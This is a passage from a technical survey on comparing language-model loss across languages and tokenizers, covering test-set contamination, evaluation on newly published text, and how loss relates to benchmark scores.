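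Much of the extra length is redundant. Compressing the text with gzip, a common file-compression program, reduces a premium of 4.0 to about 1.7. In Russian text, for instance, the first byte of almost every letter has one of only two values. A model soon learns such patterns, so these bytes enlarge the denominator but add little to the loss.

Multiplying a BPB score by the language's byte premium converts it to bits per English byte, but published premiums are too imprecise for close comparisons. Burmese has a premium of 5.10 in Arnett and colleagues' sample but 3.51 in an earlier study by Petrov and colleagues. Counting the bytes of the translations used in the test is safer.

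Token premiums are the same kind of ratio, counted in tokens instead of bytes. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa et al., 2023) found that GPT-4's tokenizer needed about 1.6 times as many tokens for Italian as for English, 3 times as many for Arabic, and up to 15 times as many for Shan, a language of Myanmar. An obvious explanation is that developers build such tokenizers mostly from English text.

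*Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (Arnett, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation by building about 7,000 single-language tokenizers across 97 languages, with the same amount of text and the same vocabulary sizes for each language. The tokenizers still needed very different numbers of tokens for the same translated sentences. Larger vocabularies lowered the counts but didn't significantly narrow the spread. Building new tokenizers from translated text for seven languages with especially high counts changed those counts by only about 1%.

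Spaces explain part of the inequality, because ordinary byte-pair encoding (BPE) doesn't merge across spaces, and some languages use many more spaces than others for the same content. SuperBPE, which does merge across them, reduced both the average token count and the spread between languages. Choosing a different vocabulary size for each language also narrowed the spread. The experiment shows that treating every language alike when building tokenizers won't make loss per token comparable between them. Arnett and colleagues didn't train language models with these tokenizers, so the experiment doesn't show how the tokenizers would affect total loss.

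### Scoring the same content in translation

The alternative is to use the same denominator for a text and all its translations. *Are All Languages Equally Hard to Language-Model?* (Cotterell, Mielke et al., 2018) shows why with the German word *Putsch* and its Czech equivalent *puč*. Even if a model predicts both words equally well, its loss per character is twice as high in Czech, only because German spells the sound *č* with four letters.

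Their measure, bits per English character (BPEC), divides the loss on a translation by the number of characters in the English version. Information parity, which Tsvetkov and Kipnis introduced in 2024, divides the loss on the English version by the loss on the translation:

$$\text{BPEC} = \frac{\text{bits for the translation}}{\text{characters in the English text}} \qquad \text{information parity} = \frac{\text{bits for the English text}}{\text{bits for the translation}}$$

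Cotterell and colleagues trained a character-level model for each of 21 languages on translated speeches from the European Parliament. French looked easier to predict than English in bits per character (BPC), at 0.78 against 0.85, but harder in bits per English character (BPEC), at 0.92 against 0.85. BPEC divides the total bits by the length of the English version, and the French versions were longer. The choice of English as the reference is arbitrary and doesn't affect the ranking.

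BPEC assumes that a translation contains about as much information as the original. Cotterell and colleagues acknowledge that a higher score can mean either that the model is worse or that the translation has more content. Mielke and colleagues made the same assumption explicit in their 2019 comparison of 69 languages, which used the parliamentary speeches and 106 Bibles. They modeled the loss on sentence *i* in language *j* as

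$$y_{ij} = n_i \times e^{d_j} \times \text{noise}$$

where *n* is the amount of information in the sentence, which is the same in every language, and *d* is the difficulty of the language for the model. Fitting both at once allowed them to use collections with missing translations. The method would go wrong if translators regularly added or removed information. Grammar can force them to, since English almost always marks whether a noun is singular or plural, and some other languages require speakers to mark how they know something.

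Mielke and colleagues could measure the effect of the translator because some languages had several Bible translations. Among 11 German Bibles, difficulty had a standard deviation of about 0.05, which corresponds to a difference of about 5% in total loss. They also tested whether translated text is easier to predict than text originally written in the language, and found no difference when they balanced the training data. Translated text had seemed about 3% easier when the models were trained mostly on translations.

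A high loss in one language also doesn't prove that the language is inherently hard to model. Cotterell and colleagues found that losses tended to be higher in languages with more word endings, with a rank correlation of 0.59. Mielke and colleagues later used better-tuned models and a new way of estimating difficulty, and found a correlation of only about 0.1 on the parliamentary speeches.

Information parity also assumes equal content, and it compares each model's loss with that model's own loss on English. A model with a loss of 80 bits on an English text and 100 on its Russian translation has a parity of 0.8. If its English loss rose to 100 bits and its Russian loss stayed the same, its parity would rise to a perfect 1, even though the model had become worse. Information parity therefore measures how evenly a model handles languages, not which of two models predicts text better.

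### Total loss on parallel sentences

*Apples to Apples?* (2026) proposes comparing the total loss on each sentence, paragraph or document with the total loss on its translations, without dividing the totals by anything. This ranks languages in the same order as BPEC, because BPEC divides all the totals by the same number.

The researchers compared this total with five other measures on 50 small models, one for each combination of ten languages and five vocabulary sizes. The models were trained on translations of the same text, about 20 million words per language. The researchers tested them on FLORES-200, a set of sentences translated into about 200 languages.

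Languages with more bytes had lower bits per byte (BPB), with a rank correlation of −0.94. Bits per character (BPC) also correlated negatively with the number of characters (−0.81), as did perplexity with the number of tokens (−0.93). Total loss had no significant correlation with any of the three counts. Chinese ranked last on both BPB and BPC.

The result for total loss is less certain than that for BPB. With only ten languages, the correlation of −0.38 between total loss and number of characters could reflect a real relationship that the test was too small to confirm. The BPB correlation is easier to interpret, because dividing similar total losses by different byte counts largely ranks the languages by text length.

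The effect on perplexity is clearest with GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on English. The last column follows from the two before it:

| Language | Perplexity per token | Loss per token, in nats | Loss per sentence, in nats | Tokens per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.77 | 3.91 | 99.3 | about 25 |
| Chinese | 32.83 | 3.49 | 277.7 | about 80 |
| Arabic | 12.22 | 2.50 | 251.0 | about 100 |
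| Russian | 9.45 | 2.25 | 248.6 | about 110 |

GPT-2's perplexity is lowest on Russian and highest on English. But when choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair, it was right 97% of the time in English and 43% in Russian; guessing would be right 50% of the time in either language. Its tokenizer breaks Russian into small fragments, many of them easy to predict from the ones before, which lowers perplexity. Total loss is lowest on English and 2.5 times as high on Russian. Because Russian has a byte premium of about 1.8, its BPB would be about 1.4 times that of English.

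The researchers found the same problem in the multilingual model BLOOM. Its training data were 31% English and 18% Chinese, with much less Arabic and no Russian. Total loss ranked the four languages by their share of the training data, while perplexity put Russian first and BPB put Chinese last. The amount of training data is only a rough guide to how well a model should do in a language, but a measure is clearly misleading if it ranks first a language that was absent from the training data.

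*Apples to Apples?* also disputes the advice in *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (Shani, Reif and colleagues, 2026) to measure loss per character or per morpheme (the smallest meaningful part of a word). That survey attributes most gaps between languages to tokenization, encoding and training data. Measuring loss per character solves the tokenizer problem within one language. Between languages, the same word can still differ in length, as *Putsch* and *puč* do, and Shani and colleagues note that characters aren't comparable across scripts.

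### When the wording changes the result

Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026), in *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations*, doubt that parallel texts make comparisons fair, because loss depends on wording as well as meaning. They used about 2,000 English news sentences, each with two German translations and a heavily reworded version of each translation. In 47% of cases, the loss per token on the English sentence fell between the losses on its German versions, so the choice of German version determined which language looked easier.

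The averages were more stable. English had an average loss of 6.91 nats per token, while the four German sets ranged from 6.43 to 6.64. Poelman and de Lhoneux then regrouped the German sentences, putting the easiest version of each into one set and the hardest into another. The easiest set averaged 5.89 and the hardest 7.23, so German could look either easier or harder than English.

This reversal is an extreme case, because nobody would normally build a test set by choosing the easiest of four versions every time. Poelman and de Lhoneux also measured averages per token and per character, not total loss per sentence. *Apples to Apples?* repeated the test with total loss and only the two independent translations. English had lower loss than both translations, and lower loss than sets made from the easier or the harder translation of each sentence. Rankings were unstable with 100 sentences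 or fewer and settled at about 500.

They left out the reworded versions, and concede that including them could have put the easiest German set below English. They argue that rewording often changes the meaning. For example, "Can you play chess?" might be about whether a board is available, unlike "Do you know how to play chess?" But translators make such choices too, and the German Bibles suggest that these choices can shift total loss by several percent. Even on parallel text, then, a gap of that size between two languages may reflect only differences in wording. A gap like GPT-2's between English and Russian is far too large for wording to explain.

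### Models that favor different languages

Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B primarily on English, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 8B on 119 languages, mainly English and Chinese. On a single Chinese text, BPC, BPB and total loss all give the same ranking of the two models. But comparing Llama's BPB on English with Qwen's BPB on Chinese can't show which model is better, and a ranking by average loss over several languages can depend on which measure is averaged.

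Suppose model P has a loss of 80 bits on the English greeting and 120 on the Russian one, while model Q has 90 and 108. Q has the lower total, at 198 bits against 200, but P has the lower average BPB, at 0.939 against 0.955. Averaging the BPB scores gives each bit in the shorter English version more weight, as it does for short documents.

Comparing the models within each language first avoids this problem. Q's loss is 12.5% higher than P's in English and 10% lower in Russian, whether the evaluator divides total loss by bytes, divides it by characters or leaves it undivided. To combine these ratios into one score, the evaluator must still decide how much weight to give each language, which depends on what the models are for. A developer serving mostly Russian speakers, for example, would choose Q.

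Good parallel texts are also scarce, and many studies use the same few public collections. Arnett and colleagues had to exclude languages from their tokenizer study if too much of FLORES-200 was already in the training text.

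## Test text that was in the training data

Dividing loss by the right number of bytes does not correct for contamination, which is the presence of test text in a model's training data. Contamination can be more or less direct, and it makes the loss partly a measure of memorization.

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) defines an exact duplicate as a training document that contains a test example word for word, apart from formatting. A near copy differs from the test text in a few words. A semantic duplicate shares only the content, such as the same programming problem in different words. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) counted near copies in the Pile and found them very unevenly spread. It warns that studies of exact copies may attribute memorization to them that near copies caused. According to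 *Merlin* (2026), a paper on removing duplicated text, the same research found that a near copy adds about 80% as much to memorization as an exact one.

A model can also benefit from training on the same kind of text as the test. A model trained on thousands of novels will probably predict a new novel better than one trained mostly on code. This is a real ability and not contamination, but we can't tell the two apart from a loss score alone.

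A little memorization goes a long way. Suppose a model needs 0.60 bits per byte for text it has never seen and 0.05 for text it has memorized. If it has memorized 5% of the bytes in a test, its score is

$$0.05 \times 0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.60 = 0.5725$$

which is 4.6% lower than it should be. On the curve that Tan and colleagues fitted to the losses of their 80 models, doubling a model from 8 to 16 billion parameters lowers the loss by about the same amount. For a lead of 1%, like Gemma 3 27B's over Mixtral 8x7B on WikiText-2, memorizing about 1.1% of the bytes would be enough.

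### What one or two copies do

The cleanest way to measure the effect is to train two models that differ only in whether their training data included the test text. *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed* (Tseng, Parcollet and colleagues, 2025) did this with LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings used to test speech recognition. Some models had 82 of the books that LibriSpeech's test sentences come from mixed into their training data, and others did not. The models had 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 15 to 60 billion tokens.

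In one comparison, training on books that contained test sentences lowered perplexity per word on those sentences from 126.34 to 123.84. The loss fell from 4.839 to 4.819 nats per word, or 0.4%. Including each book twice lowered the perplexity of a 1.4-billion-parameter model by 4.7 points. To check whether the model had simply become better at predicting books, Tseng and colleagues trained another model on 82 different books from the same collection. Its perplexity on the test sentences fell by only 0.6 points, so most of the gain came from having seen the sentences. The effect was strongest in the largest model.

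Contamination is much harder to measure in a finished model. The Pile contains the books behind nearly two-thirds of LibriSpeech's test sentences, and Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile, has slightly lower perplexity on those sentences than on the rest. But simple models that predict words from counts of short sequences, and had seen neither group, also had slightly lower perplexity on those sentences, so the sentences were evidently easier to begin with. An unusually low test loss is therefore a reason to suspect contamination, but it doesn't prove it.

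### From one copy to 3,162

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, varied the number of copies far more widely. They used the test set of MATH, which has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions and comes to about 1.4 million tokens. They trained models with 34, 62, 93, 153 and 344 million parameters on web pages, with 20 tokens per parameter, and mixed in up to 3,162 copies of the test set. The copies replaced web pages, so the total amount of training text stayed the same. (Only the largest model's training data had room for 3,162 copies.)

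For each number of copies R, they fitted a scaling law to the loss on the test set:

$$L(C, R) = E(R) + C_0(R) \times C^{-\alpha(R)}$$

C is the training compute and E is the irreducible loss. Without contamination, E was 3.594 nats per token. With 316 copies of the test text in the training data, it was 0.0347, so a large enough model would predict the test text almost perfectly. Even with one copy, almost all the models had a loss below 3.594. Taken literally, this means no amount of training on clean data could match them.

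Models trained on many copies of the test problems were clearly reproducing memorized answers. Accuracy stayed near the baseline up to about 10 copies, then rose sharply to its maximum at around 100. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell to almost zero, even for models trained on 316 copies. *Hubble* (2025) also planted test examples in training data and found that the gains did not carry over to versions with one small change.

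The result for a single copy is less certain. The clean limit of 3.594 nats is extrapolated from five small models, with one training run for each setting. It equals 5.2 bits per token, or about 1.3 bits per byte if a token covers four bytes. In Tan and colleagues' test, Falcon-H1-0.5B scored 0.65 bits per byte on new mathematics papers. The texts differ, but the gap suggests that models with more and better training data can get well below this "irreducible" loss on MATH without having been trained on it.

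Part of the single copy's benefit may also come from learning what such problems look like. Schaeffer and colleagues gave their models extra training on MATH's separate training problems, which lowered test loss for models that had seen fewer than 10 copies. They did not train a comparison model on one copy of a different set of mathematics problems, as Tseng and colleagues did with books. The rewording test can't show how much of the benefit comes from this either, because it measured accuracy, which was close to zero at one copy.

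One copy of the test also makes up a large share of the training text, at 0.2% for the smallest model and 0.02% for the largest. By comparison, a test of this length would be about one ten-millionth of the 15.6 trillion tokens used for the largest Llama 3 model. The number of copies is fixed within each fitted curve, so the test's share falls as the models grow. At 316 copies, it falls from 65% of the training text to 6%.

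Schaeffer and colleagues found that fresh data weakened the effect. They trained some models for up to 16 times as long on new web pages, without adding copies of the test text. This lowered the test loss of clean models but raised it for heavily contaminated ones. Extra training stopped helping at 32 copies for the smallest model and at only one copy for the 93-million-parameter model. Tseng and colleagues, by contrast, found that the effect on perplexity stayed about the same when they increased the training data. The two experiments differ in model size, kind of text and how far they extended training, so it is unclear which result applies to the largest models.

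### Base models that recite their tests

For released models, the best evidence of contamination is text that a model could hardly produce without having seen it. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, looked for such text in four base models from Chinese companies. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Base models often invent more questions in the same format, but some of the four wrote the next questions in the test, in order and with the correct answers.

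The researchers counted an example as leaked only if the output contained the complete question, any answer options and the reference answer, ignoring capitals and spacing. They then recalculated each model's average score over 20 tests, marking every leaked example as wrong:

| Base model | HumanEval leaked | OpenBookQA leaked | GSM8K leaked | Average score | Average with leaked examples marked wrong |
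|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0% | 0.8% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 6.7% | 0% | 5.1% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 73.8% | 0% | 4.4% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 96.3% | 85.4% | 80.1% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

HumanEval consists of programming problems and OpenBookQA of elementary science questions. For HumanEval, a match had to reproduce the reference program, so a different program that worked didn't count. ERNIE and MiMo both reproduced a typo, "examble", from one of the problems, which is strong evidence that the test was in their training data.

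ERNIE's fall from first place to last is weaker evidence about its ability, because the adjusted score gives no credit for leaked questions that the model could have solved anyway, and so probably understates what it can do. The method can also miss contamination, since a model may have memorized a text without reproducing it under these prompts. It can also flag text that a model hasn't memorized. All four models "leaked" 13% to 14% of WinoGrande, but that test consists of paired sentences that differ in one word, so a model given one can easily write the other.

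Qin and colleagues did not measure loss, but a model that recites a test in order must give many of the test's tokens high probabilities. ERNIE's loss on HumanEval would therefore probably be a poor measure of how well it predicts new code. Whether contamination changes a ranking depends on how much it differs between models. Tan and colleagues cite a 2026 paper which found that contamination inflates scores but rarely reorders leaderboards, but the leaked shares differed greatly among these four models.

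### How public tests get into training data

Contamination can happen even when developers try to prevent it. Spiesberger and colleagues searched the published training data of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers try to remove test questions from that data. At least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, appeared word for word in one of the later training sets. The developers have since fixed this. Reworded problems were even more common. Every problem in MBPP, a programming test, had at least one semantic duplicate, and no standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates the researchers found.

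Such duplicates can also raise scores on questions they don't copy. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained models on reworded versions of some reasoning questions, at about the rate they estimated for real training data, accuracy on other questions from the same test rose by 10 to 11 percentage points. This differs from Schaeffer and colleagues' result, possibly because these models were larger and the added text included worked reasoning from a stronger model. Neither experiment shows how reworded copies affect loss.

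Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) found in *Gaperon* that programs for selecting high-quality web pages tend to give very high scores to leaked test questions. If a developer keeps only the top-scoring pages, the training data may therefore contain a larger share of test text than the web does.

WikiText-2, the text behind many of the loss comparisons in earlier sections, is especially likely to be in training data because it consists of Wikipedia articles, and most large training collections include Wikipedia. The closest measurement is for another test, Common Voice, whose volunteers read out sentences from Wikipedia and other sources. Tseng and colleagues found 10,388 of its 32,796 English test sentences, almost a third, in Wikipedia articles that are part of the Pile. Most current models were probably trained on some version of the articles in WikiText-2 too, though how much they memorized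 is unknown. That version would usually be a near copy rather than an exact one, because WikiText-2 has unusual spacing and hyphens.

### Testing on newly published text

The most direct remedy is to test models on text written after they were trained. The first release of Uncheatable Eval, *Jellyfish042/uncheatable_eval* (2024), used text from the previous week or two. The project's *UncheatableEval* page has test text from nine different months between May 2024 and July 2025, and Tan and colleagues' version uses text from July 2026.

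They collect fiction, news, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and code, then remove very short samples, garbled text and near duplicates. To give every model the same text, they cut each sample until it fits within 3,584 tokens under each of eight tokenizers. Multiplying their percentage scores by 0.08 converts them to bits per byte, since each byte has 8 bits:

| Model | Average of 14 categories | English encyclopedia | Computer science papers | C++ code |
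|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.480 (6.00%) | 0.558 | 0.527 | 0.253 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.499 (6.24%) | 0.609 | 0.522 | 0.266 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.522 (6.52%) | 0.629 | 0.563 | 0.273 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.543 (6.79%) | 0.613 | 0.588 | 0.315 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.607 (7.59%) | 0.642 | 0.651 | 0.373 |

Llama 3.1 8B seems to be better than the much larger Qwen3-30B-A3B at encyclopedia articles in general, so memorization is not needed to explain its lead on WikiText-2. After Taylor and McCoy's correction for token counts, Llama's loss on WikiText-2 was about 2.2% lower than Qwen's. Its loss is also 2.5% lower on the encyclopedia articles from July 2026, although Qwen leads on the other two kinds of text in the table and on the overall average.

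Llama 3.1 8B, an update of Llama 3 8B, has a lower loss than Llama 2 7B in all 14 categories of the new text. The difference ranges from 2.7% on news to 17% on non-English encyclopedia articles. On English encyclopedia articles it is 4.6%, well below the rough estimate of 14% for WikiText-2. Memorization or errors in the estimate could account for part of that gap.

Language models also achieve low loss on new text, so memorization is not the only reason they predict well. *Investigating the Fundamental Limit* (2026) used a Llama 3 model to compress news articles from December 2025, long after the model's training. The model achieved 0.75 bits per character, compared with 2.58 for Zstd, an ordinary compression program.

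Even on new text, the ranking of models depends on how long the samples are. Tan and colleagues also scored scientific papers up to 32 kilobytes long. One of the models, RWKV7-G1J-7.2B, is recurrent, meaning it keeps a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every token. Its loss was 0.005 bits per byte lower than Qwen3-8B's in the second kilobyte, but 0.029 higher between 16 and 32 kilobytes.

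### Old passages in new text

New documents can contain old text. A program written this month may start with a standard license, and a new article may quote a famous speech. Uncheatable Eval's *LLM Compression Leaderboard (Base Model)* states that such new data cannot be in the training sets of released models. Tan and colleagues do not guarantee this, since models may have seen copies of the same content. They cannot search for copies because most companies keep their training data secret. Passages that only some models have memorized can distort a ranking by lowering those models' losses, as in the arithmetic above, while passages that every model has memorized have little effect on it.

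The test also goes out of date, because once the samples are public, developers can train on them, deliberately or not. Tan and colleagues say they must therefore keep replacing the text. In late November 2026, the leaderboard included RWKV models dated October 31, 2026, which could have been trained on text from July.

### The advantage of a later cutoff

Even if the test text is in no model's training data, some models were trained on more recent text than others. Training data that end in 2026 include names, events and software that are absent from data that end in 2023. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (2024) compared Meta's first LLaMA model with Llama 2 on text from different months. The two models compressed text from October 2017 to January 2020 about equally well. On later text, the first model's compression worsened quickly,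 while that of Llama 2, which has a later cutoff of September 2022, worsened only gradually.

*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) cites research from 2021 which found that models do worse on text from after their training period, and that increasing model size alone does not fix this. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) uses this effect to estimate when a model's knowledge effectively ends. It measures the model's perplexity on text from successive months and finds the month with the lowest relative perplexity.

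Some of Llama 3.1 8B's lead over Llama 2 7B on text from July 2026 may therefore come from its more recent training data. This is a real advantage in predicting current text, but it distorts comparisons of the models' designs or training methods. The scores alone can't separate this effect from those of the other differences between the models.

Correcting for test text in the training data is difficult because training cutoff dates are uncertain. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compared developers' stated cutoffs with the dates in the models' answers and with the benchmark's own measurements. For the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 27B, Google gave August 2024, the model's answer was November 2023, and the benchmark detected drops in knowledge at February 2023 and May 2024. A model may have seen much less text from the last months before its cutoff than from earlier years, so a single date can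 be misleading even when it is correct.

Comparing a model's results on text from before and after its training cutoff does not isolate the effect of contamination. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a collection of 23,777 puzzles, sets aside the 254 posted since May 2026 as a check. It notes that a lower score on these could mean that the models had seen the older puzzles, or only that the newer ones are harder. The same applies to loss, since news from one month may be less predictable than news from another.

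Researchers who train their own models can remove the problem by giving them all the same cutoff. *Wieszcz-XIX* describes several model families with controlled cutoffs, including TiMaGPT, 12 small English models that were each trained only on text from before a chosen year between 2011 and 2022. For models from different companies, the best available comparison uses models with similar cutoffs and text published after both.

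## Whether lower loss means a more capable model

Even a fair comparison on newly published text shows only which model predicts text better. Developers usually care more about which model answers questions correctly or writes working programs, but they use loss as a substitute because measuring it takes less effort than testing those abilities directly. Loss predicts test scores well across models of very different sizes, but much less well among models of similar strength, especially when they differ only in their tokenizers.

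### Models of many sizes

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared the losses of 31 public models with their scores on 12 tests. They measured loss on text that matched what the tests covered: web pages for knowledge and common sense, GitHub code for programming, and research papers for mathematics. Each collection had roughly 100 million characters, and the text was as recent as possible to limit contamination.

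The correlation between average score and average bits per character (BPC) was −0.93; at −1, every model would fall exactly on a straight line. A straight line fitted to the models predicted average score with a typical error of 3.1 percentage points. Within each of the three areas, the correlation was about −0.95.

These correlations depend on the choice of text. They were much weaker when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with loss on web pages, or knowledge scores with loss on code. For MMLU, an exam covering dozens of subjects, the correlation was −0.890 with loss on web pages and −0.930 with loss on textbooks. The amount of text mattered less. For the knowledge tests, about 3 million characters gave nearly as strong a correlation as the full collection.

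Three Qwen models scored much better in mathematics than their loss predicted, so Huang and colleagues looked at the tokens in each test example to which a model assigned the lowest probabilities. On the GSM8K and MATH problems, the Qwen models gave even these tokens unusually high probabilities, which suggests that they had trained on some of the examples. The researchers left the three models out of the mathematics correlation. This is reasonable if the Qwen scores were inflated, but it also makes the published correlation stronger. DeepSeek's coding models also consistently scored better than their loss predicted. Huang and colleagues suspected that these models' training data included material resembling the tests, but had no reliable way to check, and kept the models in.

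Tan and colleagues found a similar relationship in 2026 with 80 base models and text from July of that year. The rank correlation between a model's accuracy on MMLU and the size to which it compressed scientific papers and code was −0.884 (95% confidence interval −0.942 to −0.783). With all 14 categories of text, the correlation was −0.871.

Much of this correlation may come from model size. A curve based only on the number of parameters accounts for 91.5% of the variation in compressed size across the 80 models, and larger models also tend to score higher on MMLU. The correlation therefore doesn't show that lower loss indicates a more capable model when two models are the same size.

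Models with similar average losses can also have different strengths. Tan and colleagues used each model's overall score to predict its score on each kind of text, then compared the errors. Models that did better than expected on code also tended to do so on scientific papers (a correlation of 0.838), but not on news (−0.015).

### One network with 85 tokenizers

Schaeffer and Koyejo removed most of these differences by using models that Meister had trained for TokEval. The models have the same 24 layers and were trained on the same documents in the same order, but they use 85 different tokenizers. Their vocabularies range from about 64,000 to 200,000 entries, so their total parameter counts range from 0.98 to 1.60 billion.

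Schaeffer and Koyejo measured each model's bits per byte (BPB) on the text of four tests, scoring every problem together with its reference answer. For BLiMP, which asks a model to choose the grammatical sentence from a pair, they scored the grammatical sentence. If lower loss meant better performance, the correlations would be strongly negative:

| Test | Task | Correlation of BPB with score | Largest correlation that noise allows |
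|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Choosing the grammatical sentence | +0.02 | 0.90 |
| MBPP | Writing short programs | −0.22 | 0.51 |
| HumanEval | Writing short programs | −0.28 | 0.77 |
| GSM8K | Solving school math problems | −0.30 | 0.66 |

Even on GSM8K, BPB accounts for only 9% of the variance in scores, partly because the scores are noisy. Meister trained some models twice with the same tokenizer, and their scores differed by chance. On MBPP, scores varied only 1.2 times as much between tokenizers as between repeated runs, so no measure could correlate with them perfectly. The last column gives Schaeffer and Koyejo's estimates of the highest correlation possible given the noise. All four observed correlations are less than half as large as these limits, although the limits are uncertain because they come from at most 17 pairs of runs.

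Lopardo, Salim and colleagues (2026) found in *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* that tokenizers do affect what a model can do, so the weak correlations can't be explained by tokenizers having little effect. They tested 159 models, including the 14 TokSuite models that Altıntaş and colleagues had trained with different tokenizers. The gap in average score between the best and worst TokSuite models was 4.5 percentage points, averaged over five languages. On one test of analogies, scores ranged from 36% to 82%.

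Tokenizers may not be responsible for all of this gap. The TokSuite models range from 1.3 to 2.3 billion parameters because their vocabularies differ in size, and models with longer tokens saw more text. But vocabulary size can't explain the whole gap, because the models with the XGLM, BLOOM and Gemma tokenizers have vocabularies of similar size but rank very differently. Lopardo and colleagues tried to predict scores from 29 measures of the tokenizer alone. None worked reliably across models, tasks and languages, and the strongest overall correlation was 0.27.

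A tokenizer can affect a particular skill without changing the average loss much. Meister found that task accuracy was related to how a tokenizer handles digits and line breaks. For example, splitting 1234567 into 1·234·567 rather than 123·456·7 keeps the thousands and millions in separate tokens. Meister cites an experiment by Singh and Strouse (2024) in which changing how numbers were split changed accuracy on mathematics tasks by about 20%. Digits are a small part of most text, so even a large improvement in arithmetic may barely lower a model's BPB.

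Limisiewicz, who had defended BPB as an early signal of performance, objected that researchers should measure it on held-out text similar to the training data, not on the tests themselves. Schaeffer and Koyejo also measured it that way. Across the same 74 tokenizers, the rank correlation between BPB and GSM8K scores was −0.65 with BPB measured on a held-out mixture of web pages, mathematics and code, and −0.22 with BPB measured on the GSM8K problems themselves. They conclude that the held-out loss does not measure how well a model predicts math problems.

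A developer choosing a tokenizer could still use held-out loss to predict GSM8K scores, even without an explanation for the correlation, because −0.65 is about as strong as the noise in those scores allows. Held-out loss predicted the other three tests less well, with correlations of −0.26 for HumanEval, −0.16 for MBPP and +0.11 for BLiMP. When Schaeffer and Koyejo measured BPB on multilingual text, models with higher loss tended to do better on MBPP (+0.36) and BLiMP (+0.31).

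### Format, decision and rendering

Schaeffer and Koyejo explain the weak correlations by dividing the loss on a correct answer into three parts. One of their examples, from a set of school science questions called ARC-Easy, asks which piece of safety equipment keeps mold spores out of the respiratory system. The options are safety goggles, a breathing mask, rubber gloves and a lead apron.

In one common way of scoring such questions, the model sees only the question. The evaluator then computes the probability of each option's text as the continuation and counts the most probable one as the model's answer. The four options usually share only a small part of the total probability, because the model could also continue with "a respirator", "an N95 mask" or something else entirely. Here are three invented models:

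| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "breathing mask" | 1/64 | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| Probability of "safety goggles" | 1/128 | 1/32 | 1/8 |
| Probability of "rubber gloves" | 1/256 | 1/64 | 1/32 |
| Probability of "lead apron" | 1/256 | 1/64 | 1/32 |
| All four options together | 1/32 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Format term, in bits | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Decision term, in bits | 1 | 1 | 2 |
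| Loss on "breathing mask", in bits | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Bits per byte | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Option chosen | breathing mask | breathing mask | safety goggles |

The format term is the part of the loss that depends on how much probability the model gives to the four options combined, and the decision term is the part that depends on how much of that probability goes to the correct option. Model B's loss is a third lower than model A's, but it makes the same choice because it gives each of the four options four times as much probability as model A does. Model C's loss is also a third lower than model A's, but model C gets the question wrong.

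The third part, the rendering term, is the cost of the exact wording. It is zero here because each option has only one accepted wording. If the evaluator also accepted "a breathing mask", and the model found the two wordings equally likely, the rendering term would be 1 bit. In general, with F for the event that the response is one of the options and c for the correct option,

$$-\log_2 p(\text{answer}) = \underbrace{-\log_2 P(F)}_{\text{format}} + \underbrace{\left(-\log_2 P(c \mid F)\right)}_{\text{decision}} + \underbrace{\left(-\log_2 P(\text{answer} \mid c, F)\right)}_{\text{rendering}}$$

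where every probability is conditional on the question. This is the chain rule again, so the three terms add up exactly to the loss.

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test depends only on how the model divides probability among the options, so loss can change while accuracy stays the same. Schaeffer and Koyejo showed an extreme case with an untrained model that gives every token equal probability. When they scored the letters A to D on MMLU and changed only the vocabulary size, the model's bits per byte (BPB) varied between 4.34 and 10.00. Its accuracy stayed at exactly 22.95% because the evaluation software broke every tie by choosing the first option.

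The rendering term matters more on benchmarks such as GSM8K and HumanEval, where many solutions reach the same number and many programs pass the same tests. Suppose two models are equally likely to reach each possible final number, but the second is better at predicting the wording of the reference solution. A score based on the final number rates them equally, but the second has a lower BPB. Schaeffer and Koyejo can't calculate the split on these benchmarks, because nobody can add up the probabilities of all the acceptable solutions.

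They could calculate it on multiple-choice tests, and did so for 49 trained models, 16 from TokSuite and 33 from TokEval. They then measured how much the decision term changed, on average, when a different tokenizer changed BPB by one unit. These are the results for scoring the text of the answers:

| Test | TokSuite (14 tokenizers) | TokEval (24 tokenizers) |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 0.04 | 0.03 |
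| MMLU | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science questions | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| HellaSwag, choosing the end of a passage | 0.29 | 0.46 |

On ARC-Easy, a TokEval tokenizer that lowered BPB by 0.1 typically lowered the format term by 0.097 and the decision term by only 0.003. When the evaluator scored option letters instead, no value exceeded 0.18. These results are less informative because all 49 models were too weak to beat chance in that format.

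HellaSwag's values are higher partly because people wrote its correct endings, while an older language model wrote the wrong ones. A model that predicts human writing better therefore has an advantage even if it ignores the passage. Without seeing the passage, the TokEval models chose the correct ending 31% of the time, compared with 36% when they saw it and 25% for guessing.

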